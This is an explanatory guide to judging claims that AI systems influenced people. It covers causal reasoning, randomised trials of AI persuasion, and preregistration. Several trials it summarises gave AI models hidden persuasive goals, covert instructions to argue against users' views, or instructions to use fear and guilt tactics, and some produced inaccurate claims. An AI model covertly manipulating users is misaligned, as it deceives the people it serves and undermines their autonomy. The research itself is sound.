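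They also showed that the model it settles on doesn't necessarily have the best score. In the bank example, the calibrated forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Publishing 0% would score 0.02, because almost no banks would fail, and publishing 100% would score 0.08, because it would make 92% of them fail. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so a good Brier score here could be a sign that the forecast did harm.

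An evaluator can separate foresight from influence by sealing a random half of the forecasts until the month is over, perhaps with the hashing method. The sealed forecasts can't affect customers, so their accuracy measures foresight. In the bank example, only 2% of the banks with a sealed forecast of 20% would fail. The difference in failure rates between the two halves measures the system's influence.

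Forecasts don't have to be public to have this effect. If a shop's guards watch some customers more closely because a model flagged them as likely to steal, they will catch more thieves among them, even if the model flagged people at random. The shop could test this by having guards watch some other customers, chosen at random, just as closely. Acting on a forecast can also make a good model look wrong. If a company gives discounts to customers who a model predicts will leave, they may stay even if the model was right that they had been planning to go.

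### When one person acted after talking to a chatbot

Some claims of influence are about one person. Suppose a man resigns from his job after a long conversation with a chatbot, and his wife blames the chatbot. A study of similar people can put limits on the probability that she is right.

Imagine an experiment in which researchers randomly assign 1,000 people in similar jobs to use the chatbot and another 1,000 not to. Within three months, 30 people in the first group resign and 20 in the second. The relative risk (RR) is the first rate divided by the second, or 1.5. (A gap this small could easily be chance, but assume that a larger study found the same rates.)

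About 20 of the 30 would have resigned anyway, so the chatbot must have caused at least ten of the resignations. For someone in the first group who resigned, the probability that the chatbot caused it is therefore at least

1 − 1/RR = 1 − 1/1.5 = 1/3

This is called the probability of causation. It is "at least" a third because the chatbot may also have talked some people out of resigning. If it persuaded five of the 20 to stay, only 15 of the 30 resignations would have happened anyway, and the probability rises to a half. For the same reason, a relative risk of 1 doesn't prove that the chatbot had no effect on anyone, because it may have led as many people to resign as to stay.

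The minimum passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, and some American courts have used a doubling of risk as a test of whether a chemical or drug "more likely than not" caused someone's illness. But the formula works only if the two groups are comparable. People who choose to ask a chatbot about resigning are probably already unhappy at work, so comparing them with everyone else would overstate the relative risk. The result is also an average, so it may not fit an individual case. If the man had written his resignation letter a week before the conversation, the chatbot would be much less likely to be the cause.

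Doctors face the same problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, scores the answers to ten questions, four of which are especially useful here.

| Question | Points for a drug | The same question about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | 2 | Did the behaviour or the plan begin after the conversations? |
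| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | 1 | Did the behaviour fade when the person stopped using the chatbot? |
| Did it return when the patient started again? | 2 | Did it come back when they resumed? |
| Is there no other likely cause? | 2 | Can debt, illness, a friend's advice or something else explain it? |

These four answers can give a drug seven points, enough for "probable" but not for "definite", which requires nine. Doctors designed the points for drugs, so an evaluator should use only the questions.

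When a behaviour can recur, as gambling can, it helps to see what happens when the person stops and restarts using the AI. If a woman bets more whenever she uses a chatbot and less whenever she stops, over several cycles, coincidence is unlikely. A single stop is weaker evidence, because people often quit when things are at their worst and would have improved anyway. This test is impossible for a resignation, a vote or a suicide, so an evaluator can consider only the timing and other possible explanations.

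### What chat logs can add

Chat logs are the best evidence of what the chatbot and the user wrote, and when. They can show who first raised the idea of resigning, whether the man had already decided, and whether the chatbot encouraged him, warned him or only helped with the letter. They can also refute a claim, for example if the first mention of resigning comes a day after he resigned.

An evaluator can also give the same version of the chatbot the conversation up to the crucial reply and have it generate that reply many times. The advice was typical of the system if 90 out of 100 replies recommend resigning, and unusual if only one does. This measures how the chatbot behaves, but not what the man would have done after a different reply.

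Even complete logs can't settle that question. He may have talked to his brother the same evening, used a second chatbot or lied about his plans. A message such as "you've convinced me" is better evidence than a recollection months later, but people also write that to be polite, or when they have found support for something they already wanted to do.

Logs also tend to reach an evaluator only because something happened afterwards. Suppose two million people discuss resigning with a chatbot each month, and 2% of them would resign within the next month anyway (both figures are invented). Then 40,000 resignations would follow each month's conversations even if chatbots had no influence, and many of the logs would contain encouraging replies. To find out whether encouragement matters, the evaluator also needs logs from people who got encouraging replies and stayed in their jobs, and from people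 who got discouraging replies. Even then, the chatbot may have been more encouraging to people who already sounded determined to leave.

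## Set the claim beside randomised experiments on AI persuasion

An evaluator can compare the effect an anecdote implies with the average effects measured in randomised experiments. Several large trials were available by December 2026. In most of them, people agreed to talk to a persuasive AI. In one, an AI slipped arguments into conversations about other things, and the effect was about a tenth as large.

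### What one open conversation does to opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The statements covered 707 issues. In the treatment group, the model argued for a set position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

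The paper describes 76,977 participants, but this is the number of responses. Some people had more than one conversation, so fewer individuals took part. This doesn't bias the average effect, though two responses from one person provide slightly less information than responses from two people.

On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52%.

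A shift of 9.4 points is a change in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If ten people each moved from 60 to 69.4, the average would rise by 9.4 points without anyone changing sides. It would rise by the same amount if one of them moved from 3 to 97 and the others didn't move. An evaluator therefore can't use points on an agreement scale directly in a calculation about votes.

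The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.32 | p < 0.001 |
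| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 | p < 0.001 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

Tailoring had a small effect, which is a reason to doubt claims that an AI persuaded people because it knew so much about them. Most of the more effective changes worked by packing more factual claims into the conversation, but this also made the claims less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

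The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the inaccurate claims may not explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. So false claims in a transcript do not show that the chatbot changed the user's mind.

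### From opinions to actions

Most influence claims are about something that people did. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, pig farming and child poverty. Its two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each person was randomly given one petition and talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI tried to persuade roughly four-fifths of them to sign and discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with the rest. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

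The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second (both p < 0.001). Given the group sizes, the 95% intervals should be no wider than about ±2.7 points for the first figure and ±2.5 for the second. Because these figures are based on shares of people, an evaluator can use them to estimate how many acted because of the AI.

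Suppose 30% of people would sign a petition without talking to an AI (an invented figure), and a conversation with one raises this to 49.7%. By the formula for the probability of causation, the conversation caused at least 40% of the signatures that followed it (1 − 30/49.7). Even with an effect this large, up to 60% of those signers might have signed without it.

The effects on giving were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave the petition's sponsor an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about 8 pence. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the sponsor keep the money they had raised rather than switch it to another charity. In the second experiment, they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsor.

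The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. In the first experiment, an exploratory analysis gave a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, a preregistered analysis gave a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies.

These correlations are weak evidence on their own because they rest on only 15 and eight data points. By the usual approximation, the 95% intervals are about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so the true relationship could still be fairly strong. The strategies in the second experiment also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation to explain.

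The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Giving people information about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. The AI got the most signatures when it could combine all the other strategies, including asking people to plan when they would act and to imagine regretting it if they didn't.

An exploratory analysis suggests why. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If that pattern holds in elections, an AI that gets people to act may mostly be getting a candidate's existing supporters to vote. Each extra supporter who votes would add one vote to the candidate's lead, whereas winning over an opponent's voter would add two.

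### Comparisons with experts and with flip cards

In some cases the realistic alternative to an AI is a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1) and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5). Its advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did about as well as debaters who had received extra coaching.

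They also compared the AI's fundraising with that of canvassers from a firm that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), and one with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). For a charity that would otherwise have used the canvassers, the AI's effect is the difference, 14.7 pence per person.

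This result counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. The experiment is only a partial test of that prediction, because giving away some of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice and many donors are glad to make it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read one-sided flip cards. A second talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and a third talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

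In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies to the third group contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% of its replies to the second group. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The manipulative version did better on at least one measure in finance and at least one in health, so the tactics may sometimes help. Still, an evaluator who finds appeals to fear in a chat log can't assume that they worked.

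The results also varied by place and subject. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On supplements, Gemini without the manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. An effect measured in one country and on one subject is therefore only a rough guide to effects in other countries or on other subjects.

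### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all of these trials, the researchers arranged the conversations about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when nobody arranges such a conversation. They built an AI assistant with web search and voice features and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

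For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The assistant was supposed to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other 1,738 people used the assistant without this instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one openly persuasive chat about basic income during the final survey, while everyone else chatted about autumn. About 81% of each group answered that survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

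The main outcome was a three-question measure of support for basic income, and 2,566 people completed it.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (95% interval −0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share taking the AI's side on a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

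The effect of the hidden arguments is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant (p = 0.025) because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, only for movement towards the AI's side. A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.05, the usual threshold.

### Separating exposure from effect

Only 60% of the people in the hidden-argument group ever had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over the 40% who never met the topic. If the instruction had no effect on them, the average effect on the others was

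0.034/0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition of exposure, which counts people as exposed only if the assistant argued the assigned side. The instruction raised the share of people who saw such an argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 (0.000 to 0.136). That is still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between hidden and open persuasion, and the remaining factor of about five must come from something else. One likely reason is that the hidden arguments were shorter. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation when the argument was hidden and 212 when it was open.

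Timing probably matters too. People answered the questions straight after the open conversation, but they might have encountered the hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of the hidden argument was 0.14 after adjusting for exposure, or about two-fifths of the open effect. This suggests that the effect fades but doesn't establish it, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results, and people who discuss money or jobs on a given day may differ from those who don't.

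An earlier pilot on the same platform shows that hidden persuasion can work when people do discuss the topic. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant and secretly instructed it either to defend social media or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240), about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument about basic income. The pilot was not preregistered.

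### How to read the changes to the plan

The researchers published their plan in advance and list six departures from it, so readers can judge each one.

| What the researchers did | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Partway through, they added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page. | The comparison is still fair, because every group saw the same things. But only a third of the hidden-argument group had met the topic after five weeks, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary use. |
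| They compared the hidden-argument group with the other two groups combined. | This is sound for the main result. The other groups used the same assistant until the final chat, and their opinions differed by only 0.009 standard deviations. For the weekly surveys the plan named the control group alone, but neither comparison shows an effect. |
| They decided how to turn the payment question into a yes or no after registering the plan. | The 1 and 21 points help to picture the result, but the standard deviations are the firmer evidence. |
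| They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small. | Nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. |
| They changed how they predicted who would meet the topic most often, and ran a required check after seeing early results. | They found no larger effect among people likely to meet the topic often. This deserves less weight than a result that followed the plan exactly. |
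| They used a stricter test than planned for users' opinions of the assistant. | This makes a false alarm less likely and is no cause for concern. |

The researchers also label several analyses as post hoc, including the one about the last 24 hours. In another, the effect was larger when the assistant argued for basic income (0.057) than against it (0.022). An evaluator should treat such results as ideas for a new trial, since the researchers could have looked at many other subgroups.

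### How long the effects last

In all the follow-ups, opinions moved back towards where they started. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences by much more than political advertisements usually do, but most of the effect had gone after about a month.

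| Trial | Effect at first | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | One conversation with GPT-4o | 36% to 42% of the effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | A short conversation about an election | About a third after more than a month |
| Velez and colleagues (pilot) | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, which is indistinguishable from zero |
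| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) after five to ten months |

Effects on actions may be even less durable. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of the earlier conversation. A claim that an AI changed votes therefore depends heavily on when people talked to it, since a conversation on the eve of an election could matter much more than the same conversation months earlier.

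### Do paid conversations overstate real influence?

Survey experiments may exaggerate how much AI persuades people outside the study, because few people choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most important limit on their results. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, just over a month before the midterms. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the first rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

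Campaigns can start the conversation, but most people don't reply. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, an AI system texted voters on behalf of a group supporting Chris Taylor, who won. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the group targeted voters it had identified as undecided. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, the system messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 voters messaged.

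A generous estimate would assume that each conversation was with a different voter and that 21% of them switched to Taylor, as in the open conversations about basic income. That would be 2,100 voters, adding 4,200 votes to her lead, or about 0.4 votes for every 100 people texted. She won by a large margin, so the conversations almost certainly didn't decide the race. Ordinary letters may do about as well. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that one set of letters raised turnout in an earlier race for the same court by 0.6 percentage points, and another by 0.1.

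Survey experiments could also understate AI's influence. Participants talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas people may use the same assistant for years, come to trust it and hear its arguments repeatedly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides some evidence that trust matters. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Telling people that it was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less effective at correcting them. But most of the effect remained, so trust alone seems unlikely to multiply an assistant's influence many times over.

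Repeated conversations could have a larger effect. If someone argued with an assistant about the same issue once a month for ten months, and the effects simply added up, the total would be roughly two to five times the effect of a single conversation. The follow-ups suggest that each of the nine earlier conversations would retain about 14% to 42% of its original effect, which gives a total between 1 + 9 × 0.14 and 1 + 9 × 0.42. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up, and they might well level off once people have heard the arguments.

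The basic income trial mostly supports the first view. Its participants had used the assistant for a month before the hidden arguments began, and the weekly surveys showed no growing effect. The open conversation also shifted opinion in the same population by about as much as other survey experiments would suggest, so those experiments seem to estimate the effect of a conversation correctly. Their results are misleading only when applied to people who never have one.

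But the trial is a weak test of the second view. It lasted twelve weeks rather than years, and the average person in the hidden-argument group had only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The open conversation was with a chatbot inside the survey, so nobody tested an open argument from the assistant people had come to know. The instruction to the assistant was also deliberately restrained. A company could push harder, though users might notice. Even with this instruction, people in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it.

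People in the British experiments signed real petitions with their real names, which makes it hard to dismiss survey effects as mere talk. The petition results also show that a trial that measures only opinions could miss an AI's ability to mobilise people who already agree. The evidence is limited, though, because participants were paid to take part and signing a petition takes only a minute.

The dispute matters less when the claim concerns one person known to have had a long conversation about the subject. That person was exposed, so the survey experiments are the better guide. When the claim concerns a whole electorate, the evaluator first has to find out how many people had such a conversation.

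### A working range for judging an anecdote

These ranges combine the results above. They are averages for the people studied, and an individual may respond much more or much less.

| Type of contact | Outcome | Plausible average effect |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation of about 5 to 15 minutes | Opinion straight afterwards | 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale |
| The same | Opinion a month later | 3 to 6 points |
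| The same | Opinion five to ten months later | About 2 points |
| The same | A cheap action straight afterwards | 13 to 20 more signatures per 100 people, or an extra 5% to 21% of a small bonus donated |
| The same | A new donation months later | Too small to detect |
| Hidden argument in a conversation that someone else arranged | Opinion soon afterwards | 0.1 to 0.24 standard deviations |
| Hidden argument during weeks of ordinary use | Opinion, averaged over everyone targeted | 0 to 0.07 standard deviations |
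| A text message with an AI ready to reply | Votes, counting only the effect of conversations | At most about 0.2 switched voters per 100 people texted |

The last row uses the generous assumptions about Wisconsin and leaves out any effect of the text itself on people who didn't reply. The ranges for opinions come mostly from policy questions on which many people have no firm view. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections.

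None of these trials measured a major decision, such as resigning from a job or investing one's savings. The figures for petitions and small donations are probably too high for such decisions, because people have more reason to think carefully about them. An evaluator can use the figures as a rough ceiling for the average person, though a long series of conversations with someone in distress could be quite different from anything in these experiments.

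The invented consultant who claimed to have won an election needed to switch the votes of at least 3% of the 200,000 people who saw the campaign's messages. That would be quite plausible if each of them had spent ten minutes arguing with a chatbot the day before the vote, but they only read a message. At Wisconsin's reply rate, about 2,000 would have had a conversation, and even if all of them had switched, that would be only 1% of the people who saw the messages.

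## Fix the test in advance: preregistration and forecast verification

The invented consultant can no longer test the claim properly, because the election is over and the campaign didn't randomly withhold its messages from anyone. But an evaluator can test the same system fairly at the next election. If a claim matters enough to justify the effort, the evaluator should stop arguing about the past success and decide before the new test what result would count as success.

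Two established practices help to fix the test in advance. Preregistration, which developed in medicine and psychology, means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, data and analysis before anyone knows the results. Forecast verification, which comes mainly from weather forecasting, means scoring every forecast a service issues by the same rule and against the same rival.

### What researchers can find with a free hand

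A hypothesis can't fail a test if someone made it up after seeing the results. In *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", the psychologist Norbert Kerr discussed presenting such a hypothesis as if it had come first. His survey data suggested that some forms of this practice were common.

A hypothetical firm tests its chatbot on 20 separate groups of voters and finds a significant effect only among women over 50. Even if the chatbot affects nobody, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one group will show a significant effect at the 5% level. If the firm then writes that it had expected the chatbot to work on older women, a chance result will look like a successful prediction.

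*The Costs of HARKing* replies that many of the harms Kerr listed are unproven or have other causes, and that peer review and public data already give readers some protection. That may be fair for published science, but a company's announcement about its own product usually comes with neither peer review nor public data.

Flexible analysis does similar damage even when the hypothesis came first. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, 15,000 times for each situation. About 5% of such experiments should give a significant result by chance. The simulated researcher could try a few ordinary alternatives and report whichever was significant.

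| What the researcher may choose | Experiments with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Whether to add ten more people per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

If the four freedoms gave four independent chances of a false positive, the last figure would be about 36%. It is much higher because the researcher can also combine them, trying each outcome with each pair of conditions, with and without gender.

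Researchers are especially tempted to stop collecting data once the results look good. Suppose a researcher starts with ten people per group, tests for significance after adding each further person per group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. A useless treatment will appear to work 22% of the time. Rerunning an AI system until the result looks convincing is much the same.

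Simmons and his colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students. They truthfully reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard a different song (p = 0.040), a difference the song could not have caused.

*Study preregistration* recounts how the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. Critics attributed the results to practices such as selecting data and running many analyses, and pointed out that mainstream psychologists used similar methods. The parapsychologist Martin Johnson had seen the problem decades earlier. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe how he introduced a system in the mid-1970s under which his journal reviewed studies before the researchers collected any data. Wiseman and his colleagues compared 17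 years of registered and unregistered studies and found circumstantial evidence that the system helped.

### What changed when researchers registered their plans

The best-known evidence from medicine compares heart trials before and after registration became standard. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were listed in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

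The later trials also suggest why the earlier ones might have succeeded so often. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they could have reported success in between 12 and 14 trials, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their original main outcome. That would be a success rate of 48% to 56%, very close to the earlier rate.

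Anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop, because nobody assigned some trials to register and others not to. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had a direct role in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that a change in placebo use was an unlikely explanation, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). They say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

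Their list of trials raises a further doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000 and so can't have been registered before they started. Registration may still have fixed the main outcome before anyone saw the results.

Some journals publish registered reports, which are peer reviewed in two stages (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). Reviewers first judge the question, methods and planned analysis, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers from the same period. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

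Some of the gap may come from the kind of idea researchers choose to test in this format, since those who expect a failure have more reason to want guaranteed publication. Even without the comparison, a 96% success rate is hard to believe, because psychologists would have to be right almost every time and run studies large enough to detect almost every effect.

*Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons with smaller gaps, of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Both mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies. The gaps are most likely smaller because ordinary preregistration doesn't oblige anyone to publish, so some failures can still go unreported. An evaluator should ask for a promise to publish the results as well as a preregistered plan.

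The simulations show that flexibility produces false positives, whatever caused the drop in the heart trials. It is less certain how many of those errors registration prevents in practice.

### What forecast verification adds

A preregistered study usually tests a claim once, but forecasters make new claims all the time, and people remember the striking ones. Earthquake prediction has long had this problem, since people can nearly always find someone who predicted the last big earthquake.

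Seismologists responded with the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which began work in 2007. Modellers give their forecasts, or the programs that produce them, to a testing centre. They can't alter a model once its test has begun, and a revised version counts as a new model with no track record. Each forecast states how many earthquakes to expect in every square of a map, so a model that predicts many earthquakes everywhere loses credit for the squares where few or none occur. The centre scores the competing models against the same catalogue of earthquakes.

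CSEP grew out of a five-year contest in California that also showed how slowly such evidence can build up. Ya-Ting Lee, Donald Turcotte and colleagues reported in 2011 that 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more struck the test region from 2006 to 2010. Sixteen of them could be linked to another of the 31, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2010, so the five years produced only about 15 independent events.

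Hurricane forecasters get results much faster. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts an active storm's path and strength every six hours. It later measures how far each forecast position was from the storm's actual position, and compares its errors with those of a simple model based on past storms and the current storm's movement. The centre did this for decades before anyone built an AI model that might beat its forecasts.

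Google DeepMind's hurricane model therefore had a ready-made test. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, in the 2026 season through 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead, and about matched them on storm strength.

The 30% advantage is the largest at any forecast range, and it covers only part of one season. Few storms last long enough to test many five-day forecasts, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same errors. But the comparison is far better evidence than a story about one hurricane the AI got right, because it includes the storms the AI got wrong. The official forecasters are also hard to beat, because they use the AI model as one of their guides and could have matched it on storm paths by copying it.

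A company that forecasts human behaviour could adopt the same routine. It would name the rival it will be compared with before making its first forecast, publish a forecast for every question on a list that someone else chooses, and release the scores on a fixed date. This would deal with unreported attempts, rivals picked for convenience and changing definitions of success. Claims that a system influenced behaviour would still need a randomised trial.

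### Choices that can steer a test of an AI system

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that behavioural experiments on AI systems are both cheap and flexible, which makes it easy for researchers to keep changing an experiment until they get the result they want, and hard for readers to notice. Experiments on people are also flexible, but their expense limits how many versions a researcher can try. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap but give researchers fewer choices. The table draws on her list of the choices researchers can make.

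| Choice | How it can steer the result | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The tester tries several and reports the one that worked. | The exact version and the dates of use |
| Prompt | The tester rewords it until the expected answer appears. | The full text, and how many drafts came before it |
| Number of runs | The tester reports the best run, or runs some conditions more often. | The runs per question, and how to combine them |
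| Exclusions | The tester drops or retries refusals and garbled answers when that helps. | One rule for every condition |
| Stopping rule | The tester adds runs until the result is significant. | A number of runs or a date |
| AI grader | The tester picks the grader that gives the best marks. | The grader's version and instructions |

The choice of grader can substantially change a score. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how well AI models obey written rules, and had three AI graders mark some of the same stored answers. One model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by 0.22 depending on the grader, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

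To show how far such choices can change a conclusion, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She created 2,430 versions of one experiment by combining nine models, three background instructions, three distances between the number and the truth, three ways of mentioning the number, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. An index of anchoring, which is usually between 0.3 and 0.6 for people, ranged from below zero to above 1.

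A researcher could pick three models from different companies and report that AI has human-like anchoring, or pick others and report that it has none. Some of the variation in results probably reflects real differences between models and questions. But a reader who sees only one of these reports can't tell whether the researcher chose the models before or after seeing the results.

AI researchers have been slow to adopt preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, noted that AI research venues did not require it, though the NeurIPS conference had held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. Vaccaro wants conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration normal practice.

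Better reporting would help too. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers public information about each AI test result into a standard record. They applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no independent result to compare it with.

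A reader of an evaluation card would spot a missing model setting straight away but couldn't detect 40 abandoned prompts, because the card contains only what the tester published. Reuel and colleagues leave pre-test commitments to preregistration systems, so an evaluator needs both a card and a preregistration.

### A registry or a file with a date on it

The records behind a claim that "we predicted this in advance" can vary greatly in quality. Two papers from autumn 2026 describe theirs unusually openly.

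In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) studied groups of 32 AI agents that debate whether a claim is true. He predicted how few of the others' messages each agent would have to read before the groups stopped settling on the wrong answer. He wrote the prediction to a file before running the groups and recorded the file's date and hash in his own project repository. He states that "these are local records, not a third-party registry".

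Rhodes and Singer put their predictions in their analysis code. Their appendix describes these as "stated predictions rather than as a registration", because an outsider can't verify that nobody changed them later. The main text is less careful and still calls some of them "pre-registered".

In a registry such as the Open Science Framework, a third party dates each preregistration, whereas someone who controls a private repository can create a file after the experiment and backdate it. Fukushima's hash doesn't rule this out, because no third party dated it and his repository was not yet public when he wrote the paper.

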